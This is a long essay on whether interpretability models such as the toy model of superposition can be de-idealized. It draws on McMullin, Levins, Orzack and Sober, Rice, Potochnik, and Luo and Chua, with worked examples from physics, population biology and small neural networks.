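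Goodfire, an interpretability company, has both ambitious and pragmatic aims. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it says it can engineer frontier AI systems that people can understand. In *Intentional Design*, it describes using that understanding to steer what models learn during training. The field has not settled on either aim. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate research programs.

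### Can an unreachable goal be useful?

A commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable because no human could hold in mind all the detail that a large model has absorbed from the world. Even a researcher who aims only to answer any particular question, given enough time, would need all that detail to be certain of her answer, because she would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. If she settles for a well-supported answer without certainty, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

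Researchers can accept all this and still work toward more complete accounts, as physicists did when they improved Bohr's model of the atom. Hilton's target also allows gradual progress, since researchers can improve their estimates of a network's loss without ever explaining the network completely.

This reply supports the research program better than it supports the safety argument. Researchers can make better models by working toward a full account even if they never reach it, but "no feature in this network does X" is a claim about all the features. Someone who accepts that the list of features will always have gaps can still hope to make such claims more probable, but she needs some reason to believe that the gaps are harmless. A low average error does not show that missing a rare feature is harmless.

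### When a successful correction is evidence

People who hope for a full account assume that there is something definite to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism that aims to discover the "one true" algorithm behind a network's behavior, though the paper takes the pragmatic side. McMullin's argument about Galilean idealization offers defenders of realism a test, which depends on where the detail added to a model comes from.

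A falling body shows the idea. In a vacuum its speed after t seconds is gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a thin medium that resists motion in proportion to speed, the equation becomes dv/dt = g − μv, where μ measures the resistance. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, works out the solution:

v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − gμt²/2 + …

With g at 9.8 meters per second squared and μ at 0.1 per second, the vacuum formula gives a speed of 9.8 meters per second after one second. The first correction for resistance lowers this to 9.31, close to the exact value of 9.33. The vacuum model already adds up the forces on the body, so a physicist can see where to include resistance without inventing an ad hoc fix.

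McMullin required that corrections be "suggested by the model itself" (quoted in Schindler's *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*). When such a correction makes a model fit new observations, he argues, as a realist, that this supports the view that the model resembles the real object. His reasoning, which Saatsi (2015) quotes in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, is that if the model had reproduced the data without resembling the object, there would be no reason why undoing one of its simplifications should work. A correction that scientists choose only because it fits the data gives no such support.

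Researchers can add detail to the toy model in several places, including its uniform sparsity, its shared readout matrix and its copying task. McMullin called simplifications of this sort formal idealizations. He also described material idealizations, which leave part of the model unspecified for the time being, as in Rutherford's atom. The toy model has one of these too, since it does not specify what a feature in a real network is. This gap is harder to fill because nobody knows what belongs there.

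If superposition is real, McMullin's argument leads to some definite expectations:

- **Correlated features.** Since interference matters mainly when overlapping features are active together, those that often occur together should move toward perpendicular directions, and those that never do should be able to share a dimension cheaply.
- **Real networks.** Methods that assume superposition should find features in language models, and their errors should shrink as researchers put back the details that the toy model leaves out. The persistent errors that Google DeepMind describes count against at least the simplest version of this.
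- **Geometry.** Luo and Chua quote a rule from the philosopher John Earman that no effect is genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. If the pentagons vanish once features differ in importance and sparsity, they belong to the toy. Superposition itself should survive.

With enough directions to choose from, a researcher can rebuild almost any set of activations, so adding directions whenever the fit is poor would be no evidence for superposition. The reason for adding them would have to come from the toy model. McMullin also distinguished a theory's proven fertility from fertility that is only promised, and he counted only the proven kind as evidence, whereas nearly all of the toy model's fertility in 2022 was still only promised.

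Saatsi adds that before crediting a model's success to what it gets right, one should show that the model would still succeed if its false assumptions were different. Elhage's team admitted that its choice of a uniform distribution for feature values was arbitrary. Redwood Research reproduced the maps of where superposition appears and found that they looked quite different when other nonlinear functions replaced the ReLU. So the amount of superposition in a network depends on a detail of the model, even if the existence of superposition does not.

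These expectations mean little unless someone checks them in real networks. Nanda has complained about people who play with toy models, form elegant hypotheses about language models and never find out whether they are true. He considers this a crucial mistake because real models are messy. *The Pea the Mouse and the LLM*, an essay in favor of small networks, concedes that some mechanisms in the largest systems may never appear in small ones, but argues that the purpose of small networks is to learn how understanding works at all.

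That is a reasonable defense of ARC's tiny networks, which are puzzles in their own right. It is a weaker defense of the toy model of superposition, which its builders offered as a proxy for real networks. A proxy's results need to be checked against the real thing, and researchers started doing this fairly soon. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

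## The case for keeping several incompatible models

On the Galilean reading, rival models of a network should eventually merge or drop out of use. Someone who expects several contradictory models to remain in use needs to explain why one good model could not replace them all. The usual explanation comes from population biology, where Richard Levins argued in the 1960s that the qualities scientists want in a model trade off against one another.

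### Generality, realism and precision

When Levins wrote *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), population geneticists usually studied how one species evolves in a constant environment, while ecologists studied many interacting species and ignored evolution. Levins worked between the two fields and considered putting everything into a single faithful model, with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters. He objected that many of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, that the equations were too hard even for good computers, and that a solution would be a formula that meant nothing to a human reader.

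Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins claimed that they cannot maximize generality, realism and precision in the same model. Fishery biologists gave up generality and made accurate predictions about particular populations. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations that gave exact results but left out complications, much as a physics problem might leave out friction, and hoped that the differences between theory and nature would show them what to add. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models often specified only whether a curve rises or falls, so they could predict that one group of species would tolerate a wider range of conditions than another, but not by how much.

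Each choice has a counterpart in interpretability. A detailed account of how one network performs one task gives up generality. The toy model of superposition gives up realism so that one can calculate its losses by hand. Researchers who plan to add the realism later are doing what the physicists did. The rule that rarer features overlap more may hold for many networks, but it gives no numbers.

Not all of Levins's obstacles apply to neural networks, though. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing about how a network learns is hidden. Researchers can record every weight and activation, and a computer can run the whole network. A copy of a language model is a perfectly realistic and precise model of it, but it explains nothing. Only the third obstacle remains at full strength, so the main conflict for interpretability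 is between completeness and what a person can understand. Better tools could ease this conflict by letting people work with more detail.

### Results that survive a change of model

If every model is partly false, a model's result might come from its false parts. To guard against this, Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify differently. He called a result a "robust theorem" if all the models produced it, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

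A stripped-down version of one of his models shows what he had in mind. A population lives where 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, and it has a fixed amount of fitness to divide between the two conditions, w for wet and 1 − w for dry. Growth multiplies from year to year, so the long-run growth rate is

w^0.7 × (1 − w)^0.3

which is highest at w = 0.7. A population that put everything into wet years would die out in the first dry one. If wet and dry patches instead lie side by side and every animal uses both, growth depends on the average, 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w), and it is best to specialize completely in wet conditions. Levins found the same contrast between variation in time and variation in space with a second model built on different assumptions. A third model, which follows a single gene, also supported the conclusion that uncertainty favors a wider range of tolerance.

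Agreement can also mislead. In the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

a population x grows at a rate set by r until it reaches K, the number that the environment can support. From this equation one can derive that species with a high r have smaller populations on average, and a separate model of predators and prey leads to the same conclusion. But in both models a high r speeds up population crashes as well as growth, which nobody intended. Levins noted that adding a term −px, for outside predators, can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

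The toy model of superposition passes a small test of robustness. Whether features take a range of values or are simply on or off, the network does best to put two rare features in one dimension, but to drop one of the two if they are common. The point at which dropping one becomes better differs between the two versions. If the network outputs the average value of any feature it drops, that point comes when each feature is active 4/7 of the time if features take a range of values, and 1/3 of the time if they are on or off (1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped on-or-off feature instead). Both versions assume that the network copies its input and that the researcher chooses the features, so their agreement is no evidence for either assumption.

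Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that guide interpretability: features are directions, circuits occupy identifiable parts of the network, only a few features matter on any one input, and complex computations consist of simpler ones. If several models all share one of these assumptions, similar results from them are not evidence for it.

### Which trade-offs survive criticism

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected both the trade-off and the argument from robustness. Against the trade-off, they compared the equation dN/dt = rN, in which a population grows without limit, with one that has an extra term:

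dN/dt = rN + αN²

When α is negative, the new term represents crowding. The longer equation covers every case the shorter one does, because α can be zero, and it also covers crowded populations. Orzack and Sober called a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes more variables known to have an effect. By these definitions, the longer equation is both more general and more realistic, and it still gives exact predictions once a biologist has measured r and α.

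Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that all three qualities could increase together, and that he had denied only that anyone could maximize them together. He pictured each available model as a point on a graph, with one quality on each axis. A poor model near the origin can improve in both qualities. It has less room to do so as it approaches the boundary of what is possible at the time, and at the boundary one quality can increase only if the other decreases. A single best model exists only if the boundary has a corner where both qualities are at their highest, and Levins placed the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

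He also disputed the example. In mathematics zero is just another value of α, but a biologist has to look for every factor she adds to a model and think about its effects. Even a slightly negative α replaces endless growth with a limit on the population.

Later defenders disagree about how deep the trade-off goes. Odenbaugh (2003) argues in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* that Orzack and Sober's criticism fails because Levins was describing how people with limited abilities build models, and not only the formal properties of equations. Plutynski (2006) extends Levins's view to evolutionary genetics in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*. Weisberg thinks some of the conflict comes from logic and mathematics themselves. He and John Matthewson distinguish three types of trade-off in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*.

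In one strict case, a model in which r lies between 0.1 and 0.3 fits every possible population that a model with r = 0.2 fits, and many more. Specifying r more precisely always reduces the number of possible populations the model covers, but not necessarily the number of actual ones, since all the real populations of interest might have r close to 0.2.

So the claim that every gain in one quality requires a loss in another is false, and Levins did not make it. In practice, though, people with limited means usually cannot maximize every quality at once, and there are a few stricter conflicts, such as the one between precision and possible targets. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* similarly treats another trade-off as a matter of degree that scientists should handle differently in different contexts. Levins's general argument alone does not show that interpretability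 needs several incompatible models. A pluralist has to identify the particular aims that conflict.

Orzack and Sober objected that robustness does not make a result true if all the models that agree on it are known to be false. Levins replied that each model combines a shared core with parts that vary. If the result follows from the core with every admissible version of the other parts, the core alone is enough for it. Showing that the core is true still requires observation. Robustness therefore establishes less than the line about independent lies suggests, but it remains useful for finding out which assumptions a result depends on.

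### Five partial models of a network

Interpretability researchers work with at least five partial models of how a network holds and uses information. The last column sorts these models by Weisberg's criteria, which goes beyond what their developers have written, so it is open to dispute.

| Partial model | What it assumes | What it explains | Where it conflicts with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sparse directions | Each feature is one number along one direction, rarely active and unrelated to the others | Why neurons respond to several unrelated things | With the next two models, over whether overlap is harmful and what counts as one feature |
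| Correlated low-rank geometry | Features occur together in patterns, so a few dimensions capture most of the variation | Why related features might have similar directions | With independent directions, because overlap can be useful |
| Multidimensional features | Some features fill a plane or follow a curve | How a network could represent a cycle, such as the time of day | With independent directions, over how many features there are |
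| Parts of the weights | The weights split into parts, few of which matter for any one input | Which pieces of the network do the work on a given input | With models of activations, only if both claim to identify the network's basic units |
| Computation in superposition | Each neuron helps to compute many features, and the network limits the resulting errors | How a network can compute more functions than it has neurons for | With models of storage alone, over whether some small connections have a purpose |

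The conflict over overlap is real. The earlier network with weights W = [1, −1] represents its two features in opposite directions, so when both are active at 0.8, it outputs zero for each. If the features instead point the same way, with both weights equal to 1/√2, the network recovers (0.8, 0.8) exactly but turns (0.8, 0) into (0.4, 0.4).

Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur together. If active features always have equal strength, pointing them the same way gives a lower loss when both are active on more than a fifth of the inputs that contain either. For independent features at 95% sparsity, that share is 2.6%. Researchers with different assumptions will therefore reach incompatible conclusions about the same two features in the same network. One who assumes independence will treat a positive overlap as damage, while one who assumes strong correlation will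 treat it as an efficient way to store the pair.

Multidimensional features are another source of disagreement. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. Someone looking for one-dimensional features could approximate each time by the nearest of 24 directions, one for each hour. The error is largest at half past the hour, when the nearest direction is 7.5 degrees away and the error is 13% of the vector's length. The largest error falls to 6.5% with 48 directions and 3.3% with 96, and it keeps shrinking as more are added. On the multidimensional account, the network has a single feature with two coordinates, and the error is zero. The two accounts also treat overlap differently. Directions for neighboring hours overlap almost completely, which would be severe interference if they were separate features, but on a circle the overlap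 reflects the fact that 3 p.m. is close to 4 p.m.

Other rows of the table describe different parts of one job. Levins distinguished alternative models of the same phenomena from complementary models of different aspects of a problem, and from nested models, where one model explains what another assumes. An account of activations and an account of weights are mostly complementary, because a network can have both features in its activations and separable parts in its weights. An account of a circuit that takes its features as given and an account of how the network stores those features are nested.

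Computation in superposition mostly extends the storage model, but the two can suggest different explanations for small connections. In the absolute-value network, one neuron lowers an output to cancel interference from another. A researcher thinking only about storage might dismiss such a connection as a side effect of overlap. She can test this by removing the connection and measuring whether the loss goes up, so settling the disagreement doesn't require keeping both models.

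Veit (2020), in *Model Pluralism*, separates several positions that people often conflate. Almost everyone accepts that different phenomena need different models, and a growing number accept that different aspects of one phenomenon do too. A stronger view is that scientists sometimes need several models for a single aspect, and Veit thinks they almost always do. Complementary models of activations and weights support only the weaker views. To defend the stronger one, a pluralist has to find a question, such as what features a network has, that no single model can answer well enough.

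Veit also thinks Weisberg "needlessly restricts" multiple-models idealization to incompatible models, since compatible models can also strengthen confidence in a result. That is true, and Levins's method does not require the models to contradict one another in every respect. But without the restriction, nearly all science would count as multiple-models idealization, and Veit quotes the philosopher Angela Potochnik's worry that the label would become a "dustbin category". The narrower definition is more useful for interpretability because it excludes cases where a field is only dividing up its work and can still expect to combine the pieces into one account.

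### Pluralism among people who study networks

Among these authors, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) state a pluralist view most clearly, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They object to the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts. Their main example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. Researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no uniquely correct set of features to find, whereas many researchers take feature splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the true ones. In the paper's view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behavior, so the best one for detecting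 deception could differ from the best one for understanding how a model generalizes.

Part of their case concerns levels. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule without treating any of these as the only real level, and an explanation at one level often fits inside an explanation at another. This is a good argument against insisting on one level of description, but nested explanations are compatible, so it gives no reason to expect contradictions. Feature splitting is closer to what Weisberg meant, because two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently. But the broad features might be groups of the narrow ones, in which case the dictionaries differ only in how detailed they are. Williams and colleagues recommend combining models that cut across one another, but they do not identify two aims that no single decomposition of a network could serve together.

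Simon and colleagues start from a similar variety of models and hope to reduce it. They want a theory of how networks learn, and they rely heavily on simplified cases they can solve exactly. One is the deep linear network, which has many layers but no nonlinear functions. Its features change during training, and it learns the strongest patterns in the data first, but it can compute only linear functions of its input. Another is the linearized network, which can compute nonlinear functions but whose features do not change during training. The two models cannot both literally describe the same network, because its features cannot both change and stay the same.

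For now, researchers use both deep linear and linearized networks. Simon and colleagues write that each of the newer nonlinear toy models "captures a slice" of learning and that no unified framework has emerged. But the first open problem they list is to find a solvable model that combines the strengths of deep linear and linearized networks. They accept that a good theory will leave out detail, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless, but they want it to describe training, internal representations and final weights "in a single picture". They divide the labor between interpretability, which they compare to biology, and their own theory, which they compare to physics.

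Researchers who defend work on small networks are not necessarily pluralists either. Those who intend to build up from small networks to realistic ones are closer to the Galilean plan.

### Does pluralism excuse a failure to unify?

A critic could say that pluralism makes unfinished work look finished. Researchers with several inadequate models could claim that their subject requires several models and stop trying to improve them. Veit cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher for another explanation of variety, in which scientists pursue different theories as a sensible way to divide up the search for the right one. On that view, the variety should end once they find it.

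Research on very wide networks gives the critic a good example of a connection that a pluralist would miss by declaring two accounts permanently incompatible. Early theorists found that as width goes to infinity, training hardly changes a network's internal features. Others then found a different infinite limit in which the features do change. Later work showed that the scale of the network's output largely determines which account applies. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

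Levins's graph also helps the critic, because models that are still far from the boundary can improve in every respect, so having several of them is no evidence of a trade-off. Levins asked believers in a single best model to prove their case, but that does not establish whether today's models of neural networks have reached the boundary. Pluralists have to show that they have, by naming two aims and giving evidence that a model cannot improve on one without getting worse on the other.

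The time-of-day example shows how easily such evidence can mislead. A researcher who uses only one-dimensional features has to choose between a short list and an accurate one. Representing the time of day as a circle is both shorter and more accurate, so the trade-off came from restricting the model to one-dimensional features. The circle may have other drawbacks, because she now needs a method for finding out which features are circular, but that would be a different trade-off and would need its own evidence.

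Correlated features make a better case for pluralism. In a toy model with 400 features, each of the 79,800 pairs could have its own correlation. A model with all these correlations includes the independent model as a special case, just as Orzack and Sober's longer equation includes the shorter one. But researchers would have to measure the correlations, and the simple calculations that make the toy model useful would no longer work. One researcher might reasonably keep the independent model to explain why superposition happens at all, while another uses the correlated model to predict which features will have similar directions.

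Even this conflict might not last. Levins hoped to replace many details with a few summary quantities, which he called sufficient parameters. In his work, changeable weather, patchy habitats and scarce food affected species in similar ways because each made the environment more uncertain, so a single measure of uncertainty could replace all three. Simon and colleagues suggest that networks may likewise learn from a small set of statistics about their data, and ask what those statistics are. If a few numbers could summarize the 79,800 correlations, one model might represent correlated features realistically and still be simple enough to understand.

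## The view that de-idealization is not a matter of putting detail back

The Galilean and multiple-models readings differ on whether modelers should eventually restore the detail they left out. But on both readings, a modeler starts with the full system and removes detail, so de-idealization would mean putting that detail back. Several philosophers of science think this account of modeling is wrong, and their objections apply well to the toy model of superposition.

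### Models that start out simple

Knuuttila and Morgan point out that scientists often never had a full description to simplify. They start with something already simple, sometimes mathematics from another field. The Ising model of magnets, for example, has served as a template for models of neural networks and of peer pressure. An economist who borrows it to model peer pressure among teenagers has not removed any facts about them, so she has no omitted facts to put back.

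The toy model of superposition is similar. Elhage and colleagues could not have built it by removing features from a language model, because nobody knew what those features were. They wrote down a small compression network and chose its features themselves, so there is no known detail to put back.

Knuuttila and Morgan divide de-idealization into four kinds of work, with examples from economics. One kind, recomposing, means adding causes that the model leaves out, which tends to alter the role of those already in it. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), so ten years at 0.7 count as seven. To explain why people value the same state of health differently, an economist might add age, nationality and family circumstances to her model. These factors are related, so adding family circumstances can change the apparent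 effect of age.

Reformulating changes a model's mathematical form. Game theorists can write a game as a table of payoffs or as a branching tree of moves. The tree, unlike the table, has a natural place to add what each player knows when choosing. A model may also depend on its form to hold together, in which case undoing that choice of form means building a new model.

Concretizing gives an abstract concept definite content. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an ideal economic man with perfect knowledge and foresight. Making this man realistic takes more than removing some of his knowledge, because people face genuine uncertainty, which Knight distinguished from risk because it can't be described with probabilities. Knight also later concluded that his economic man had no intelligence and was really a slot machine. A realistic version would need a theory of reasoning, which the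 original lacked.

The fourth kind, situating, fits a model to particular cases, and a version that suits one case may need rebuilding for another. Economists developed separate versions of the supply-and-demand diagram for racehorses, which have few buyers and sellers, and for fish, which spoil. When they applied the diagram to labor, they had to reinterpret unemployment as a choice of leisure over work.

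Knuuttila and Morgan do not discuss the toy model, but it would need all four kinds of work. Adding correlations between features would be recomposing. Giving the network separate matrices for storing and reading would be reformulating. Each feature would then have two directions instead of one, so the formula for a feature's share of a dimension would have to be redefined. Researchers would also have to decide what a feature in a real network is (concretizing) and fit the model to a particular layer of a particular network (situating).

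None of this shows that de-idealization is impossible. Economists, for example, turned the abstract notion of utility, the value a person gets from a good, into quality-adjusted life years that health services can use. The Galilean plan can survive if its supporters accept that they will have to invent much of the missing detail and that the result may no longer be recognizable as the toy model.

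### Distortions woven through a whole model

Even a modeler who knows exactly what she left out may be unable to restore it piece by piece. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that many models do not divide into an accurate part that does the work and an inaccurate part that scientists could replace. One of his examples is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its temperature and R a constant. The theory behind the law assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and have statistically independent velocities. These assumptions let physicists apply theorems from statistics. Without them the theorems no longer apply, so Rice thinks no accurate core would be left.

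He also argues that idealizations often distort things that matter. If two versions of a gene have shares p and q in a population, the Hardy–Weinberg model predicts that the three possible combinations will have shares p², 2pq and q² in every later generation. The model assumes an infinite population, but in any real population chance alone changes the shares, which biologists call drift. Because drift makes a difference, assuming an infinite population is not a minimalist idealization, which is supposed to distort only what makes no difference.

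Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, explains how such models can still be useful. Physicists study fluids with a lattice gas, in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid in only six directions and follow a simple rule when they collide. No real fluid is like this, yet the lattice gas reproduces many patterns of real flow. Physicists use the term universality when systems with very different parts behave alike on a large scale. Rice argues that, because of universality, a model can show how large-scale behavior depends on, for example, viscosity, even if it misrepresents everything at smaller scales.

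His biological case is a model of eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic. The ducks often dive most at the start and end of the foraging period, when strong currents make diving least profitable. The model divides a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps and finds the schedule that gains the most energy. Once it includes digestion time, the best schedule matches the observed one. Biologists use such models to explain behavior as a product of natural selection, but the models assume infinite populations and offspring identical to their parents, so the selection they describe could not happen among real ducks.

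Some of Rice's examples support him better than others. In classical physics, the bell curve for molecular velocities still holds at equilibrium when the molecules attract one another, so that part of gas theory does not depend on assuming there are no forces between them. The assumption of an infinite population is also easy to relax by itself. With p at 0.6 and 50 animals, each carrying two copies of the gene, drift typically shifts p by about 0.05 in one generation, compared with about 0.005 for 5,000 animals. A biologist can therefore calculate how much this assumption matters while keeping the others.

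Anyone who proposed that toy networks and language models belong to the same universality class would also need evidence that the two behave alike. Rice allows scientists to rely on universality before they can explain it, but they cannot know that it holds without comparing the model with its target.

Angela Potochnik objects that scientists often don't want to remove their idealizations. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik denies that idealizations are a first step to be improved on later. Whether an idealization is acceptable depends on the aim. Assuming an infinite population is useful for studying natural selection because it removes drift, which also makes it useless for studying drift.

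Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, adds that scientists keep using idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available. Extra accuracy can hide the pattern that made an explanation valuable. Game theory shows how cooperation can benefit everyone involved, whether bacteria or governments. A biologist who added the genetics of one cooperative species would explain that species better, but the explanation would no longer apply to governments.

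This is a good reason to keep simple models, but they still need to be checked. Potochnik herself notes that the ideal gas law breaks down at low temperatures and high pressures. Someone had to discover those limits, and they matter to anyone deciding whether to use the law.

### Close enough for a purpose

Luo and Chua accept that scientists often have good reasons to keep an idealized model. They argue that de-idealizing it requires only showing that it is close enough, in the respects that matter for some purpose, to something more realistic, which may be a set of measurements or another model with its own idealizations. On their view, scientists don't have to describe the target fully or replace the model.

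A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing when someone walks, but useless for studying facial expressions. The same is true of numerical approximations. Physicists often replace sin θ with θ, which is off by about 0.005% at 1 degree and 4.7% at 30 degrees. The purpose determines how much error is acceptable, but not how large the error is.

This account distinguishes checking a model from replacing it. Researchers who keep using the basic toy model after more realistic versions appear may have checked it and found it good enough for their question. Their continued use of it is then weaker evidence against the Galilean reading than it first seemed, at least where they can cite the check.

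Luo and Chua's first procedure stays within one family of models and varies a parameter. The van der Waals equation extends the ideal gas law:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another and b the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law. For a real gas they are fixed and not zero, but their effect shrinks as the gas spreads out. To a first approximation,

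P = (nRT/V) [1 + (n/V)(b − a/RT)]

so the correction is proportional to the density n/V. One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin shows the difference. In a 25-liter container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation 0.994, a gap of 0.4%. In half a liter, the full equations give 49.9 and 40.0 bar. An engineer can see from this when the simpler law is safe to use. The van der Waals equation is still idealized, since it treats molecules as hard, featureless spheres, but it predicts real gases better and allows for condensation into a liquid, which the ideal law does not.

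Rice uses the same law as Luo and Chua to argue the opposite, and both sides have a point. Physicists can relax two of the law's assumptions and measure the consequences, so they are easier to separate than Rice suggests. But physicists keep the rest of the theory when they do this, and Luo and Chua agree that many models have no convenient parameter to vary.

Black holes are their main example of such a case. The earliest models were exact solutions of Einstein's equations, which physicists could find only by assuming a high degree of symmetry. In Karl Schwarzschild's solution, which is perfectly spherical, the curvature of space-time grows without limit toward the center. One standard measure of it is proportional to 1/r⁶, so halving the distance r multiplies it by 64. Physicists call this a singularity, and for a long time many suspected that the assumed symmetry produced it by making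 everything fall exactly toward one point. The equations are nonlinear, so physicists could not simply add a little irregularity and follow the effect.

The second procedure is to look for the same feature in a different, more realistic family of models. Starting in 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved singularity theorems that do not assume symmetry. They defined a singularity as a path through space-time, of the kind light or a falling object follows, that ends after a finite length and cannot continue. Their theorems assume some general conditions, such as that energy density is never negative. The theorems also assume a trapped surface, which is a closed surface so deep in a gravitational field that even light sent outward from it converges. This left open whether trapped surfaces ever form. In 2009 the mathematician Demetrios Christodoulou showed that they can develop from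 a broad range of starting conditions that include none.

Infinite curvature and a path that ends are different ideas, and one can occur without the other. Luo and Chua argue that the two ideas are continuous enough, because both mark a place where the theory stops describing what happens. The check therefore justifies believing that collapsing matter produces singularities, but it doesn't justify every detail of Schwarzschild's solution.

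Comparisons between families can also cross domains. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only by assuming that space-time is flat at infinity. Some argue that these waves nevertheless carry energy, because they resemble electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. Luo and Chua warn that such an argument requires a physical resemblance as well as similar equations. Here the physical resemblance includes the way both kinds of wave become measurable far from their source.

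Their third procedure compares a model's predictions with measurements over time. An early calculation from Newton's theory gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. In the eighteenth century Alexis Clairaut carried the same calculation further, and the gap closed. On this view, a single successful prediction counts for much less than successive refinements that keep shrinking the error across different kinds of measurement, even if no theory dictates those refinements. The remaining error should also show where the model is safe to use.

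The Ising model earned acceptance in this way. At first, most physicists thought it was irrelevant to real magnets. In the 1960s, measurements of gases near their critical point gave a value of about 4.2 for δ, a number that describes how pressure varies with volume there. Older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model predicted 5.2, so the older theories were off by 1.2 and the Ising model by 1.0. The Ising model's advantage was small, but later refinements and better experiments brought prediction and measurement closer together.

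McMullin dismissed corrections that merely fit the data. Luo and Chua reply that fitting many kinds of data for a long time is hard, and that Bohr's model of the atom eventually failed to do it. They concede that some readers may not want to call this third procedure de-idealization. Whatever the procedure is called, "close enough" is a demanding test only if scientists state the purpose and the tolerable error before they look at the result.

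### Checking the toy model of superposition

Luo and Chua write only about physics, so applying their procedures to superposition goes beyond what they claim. The first procedure carries over most easily, because the toy model already has a parameter for sparsity. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, when each feature was active 5% of the time, sharing the dimension produced a twentieth of the loss from dropping a feature. When each is active 1% of the time, sharing produces a hundredth. The advantage keeps growing as features become rarer, so it does not depend on a lucky choice of sparsity.

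Correlation can be a parameter too. Suppose each feature is still active 5% of the time, but let q, the probability that both are active at once, vary. If the features point in opposite directions, the average loss is q/3. If they point the same way, each output is the average of the two inputs, and the loss is 0.05/3 − q/4. (Both formulas set the biases to zero and assume that the strengths of the two features are unrelated.)

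| When one feature is active, how often the other is too | Loss with opposite directions | Loss with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 20% | 0.0033 | 0.0142 |
| 57% | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 80% | 0.0133 | 0.0067 |

Whether assuming independence is accurate enough depends on the question. The assumption correctly identifies the better of these two arrangements until the features occur together 57% of the time. It becomes inaccurate for estimating the size of the loss much sooner, because when the features occur together 20% of the time, the loss is already four times that for independent features.

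Rice's worry also has some merit here. The earlier comparison of these two arrangements assumed that active features always have the same strength. Under that assumption, the switch comes at 33% on the table's measure, instead of 57%. The effect of relaxing one assumption depends on another, so testing the toy model's assumptions one at a time could be misleading about what happens when several fail together.

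Varying parameters can justify a claim about a range of toy networks. To extend that claim to a language model, researchers would need to know where in the range the model's features fall, much as engineers look up the constants a and b for a particular gas. Every network in the range still copies its input and has features that a researcher chose, and adding correlations does not turn it into a transformer.

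The second procedure would be to check whether "feature" means the same thing in the transformer as in the toy model. In the toy model, a feature is a number in the input. It is rarely active, the network represents it as a direction, and changing it changes the output in a known way. In a transformer, researchers have no list of input features to start from. They may call something a feature because a sparse autoencoder finds a direction for it, because people recognize what it responds to, or because altering it changes the model's behavior. These criteria may not pick out the same things. For example, a direction might be active only on the names of cities and have no effect on what the model writes about them.

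If the criteria mostly agree, and continue to agree in increasingly realistic networks, then researchers are somewhat justified in using the toy model to explain why a transformer's neurons respond to several unrelated things. That agreement would not justify expecting pentagons, just as the singularity theorems do not imply that real black holes are perfectly spherical. If the criteria disagree, the toy model's results could be correct but have little bearing on the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

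This case is harder than that of black holes, where both definitions of a singularity belong to the same theory. It is closer to the comparison between gravitational and electromagnetic waves, because similar formulas may describe different things. Researchers can write a transformer's activations as a sum of a few directions, but that alone does not show that the network uses those directions the way the toy network uses its features.

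In the third procedure, researchers would derive predictions from the toy model and test them on trained models. One prediction is that rarer features overlap more. That prediction is loose enough that other explanations could also imply it, so confirming it would only weakly support the toy model. A predicted amount of interference, with a stated margin of error, would be a better test.

The pattern of the errors would also help researchers identify which assumption is wrong. Suppose a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild part of a model's activations. If the failures cluster on inputs where many features are active, the assumption of sparsity may be wrong. If they cluster on dates and times of day, the problem is more likely the assumption that every feature has a single direction. Researchers could then change the suspect assumption and see whether the error shrinks, as Clairaut did with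 the Moon.

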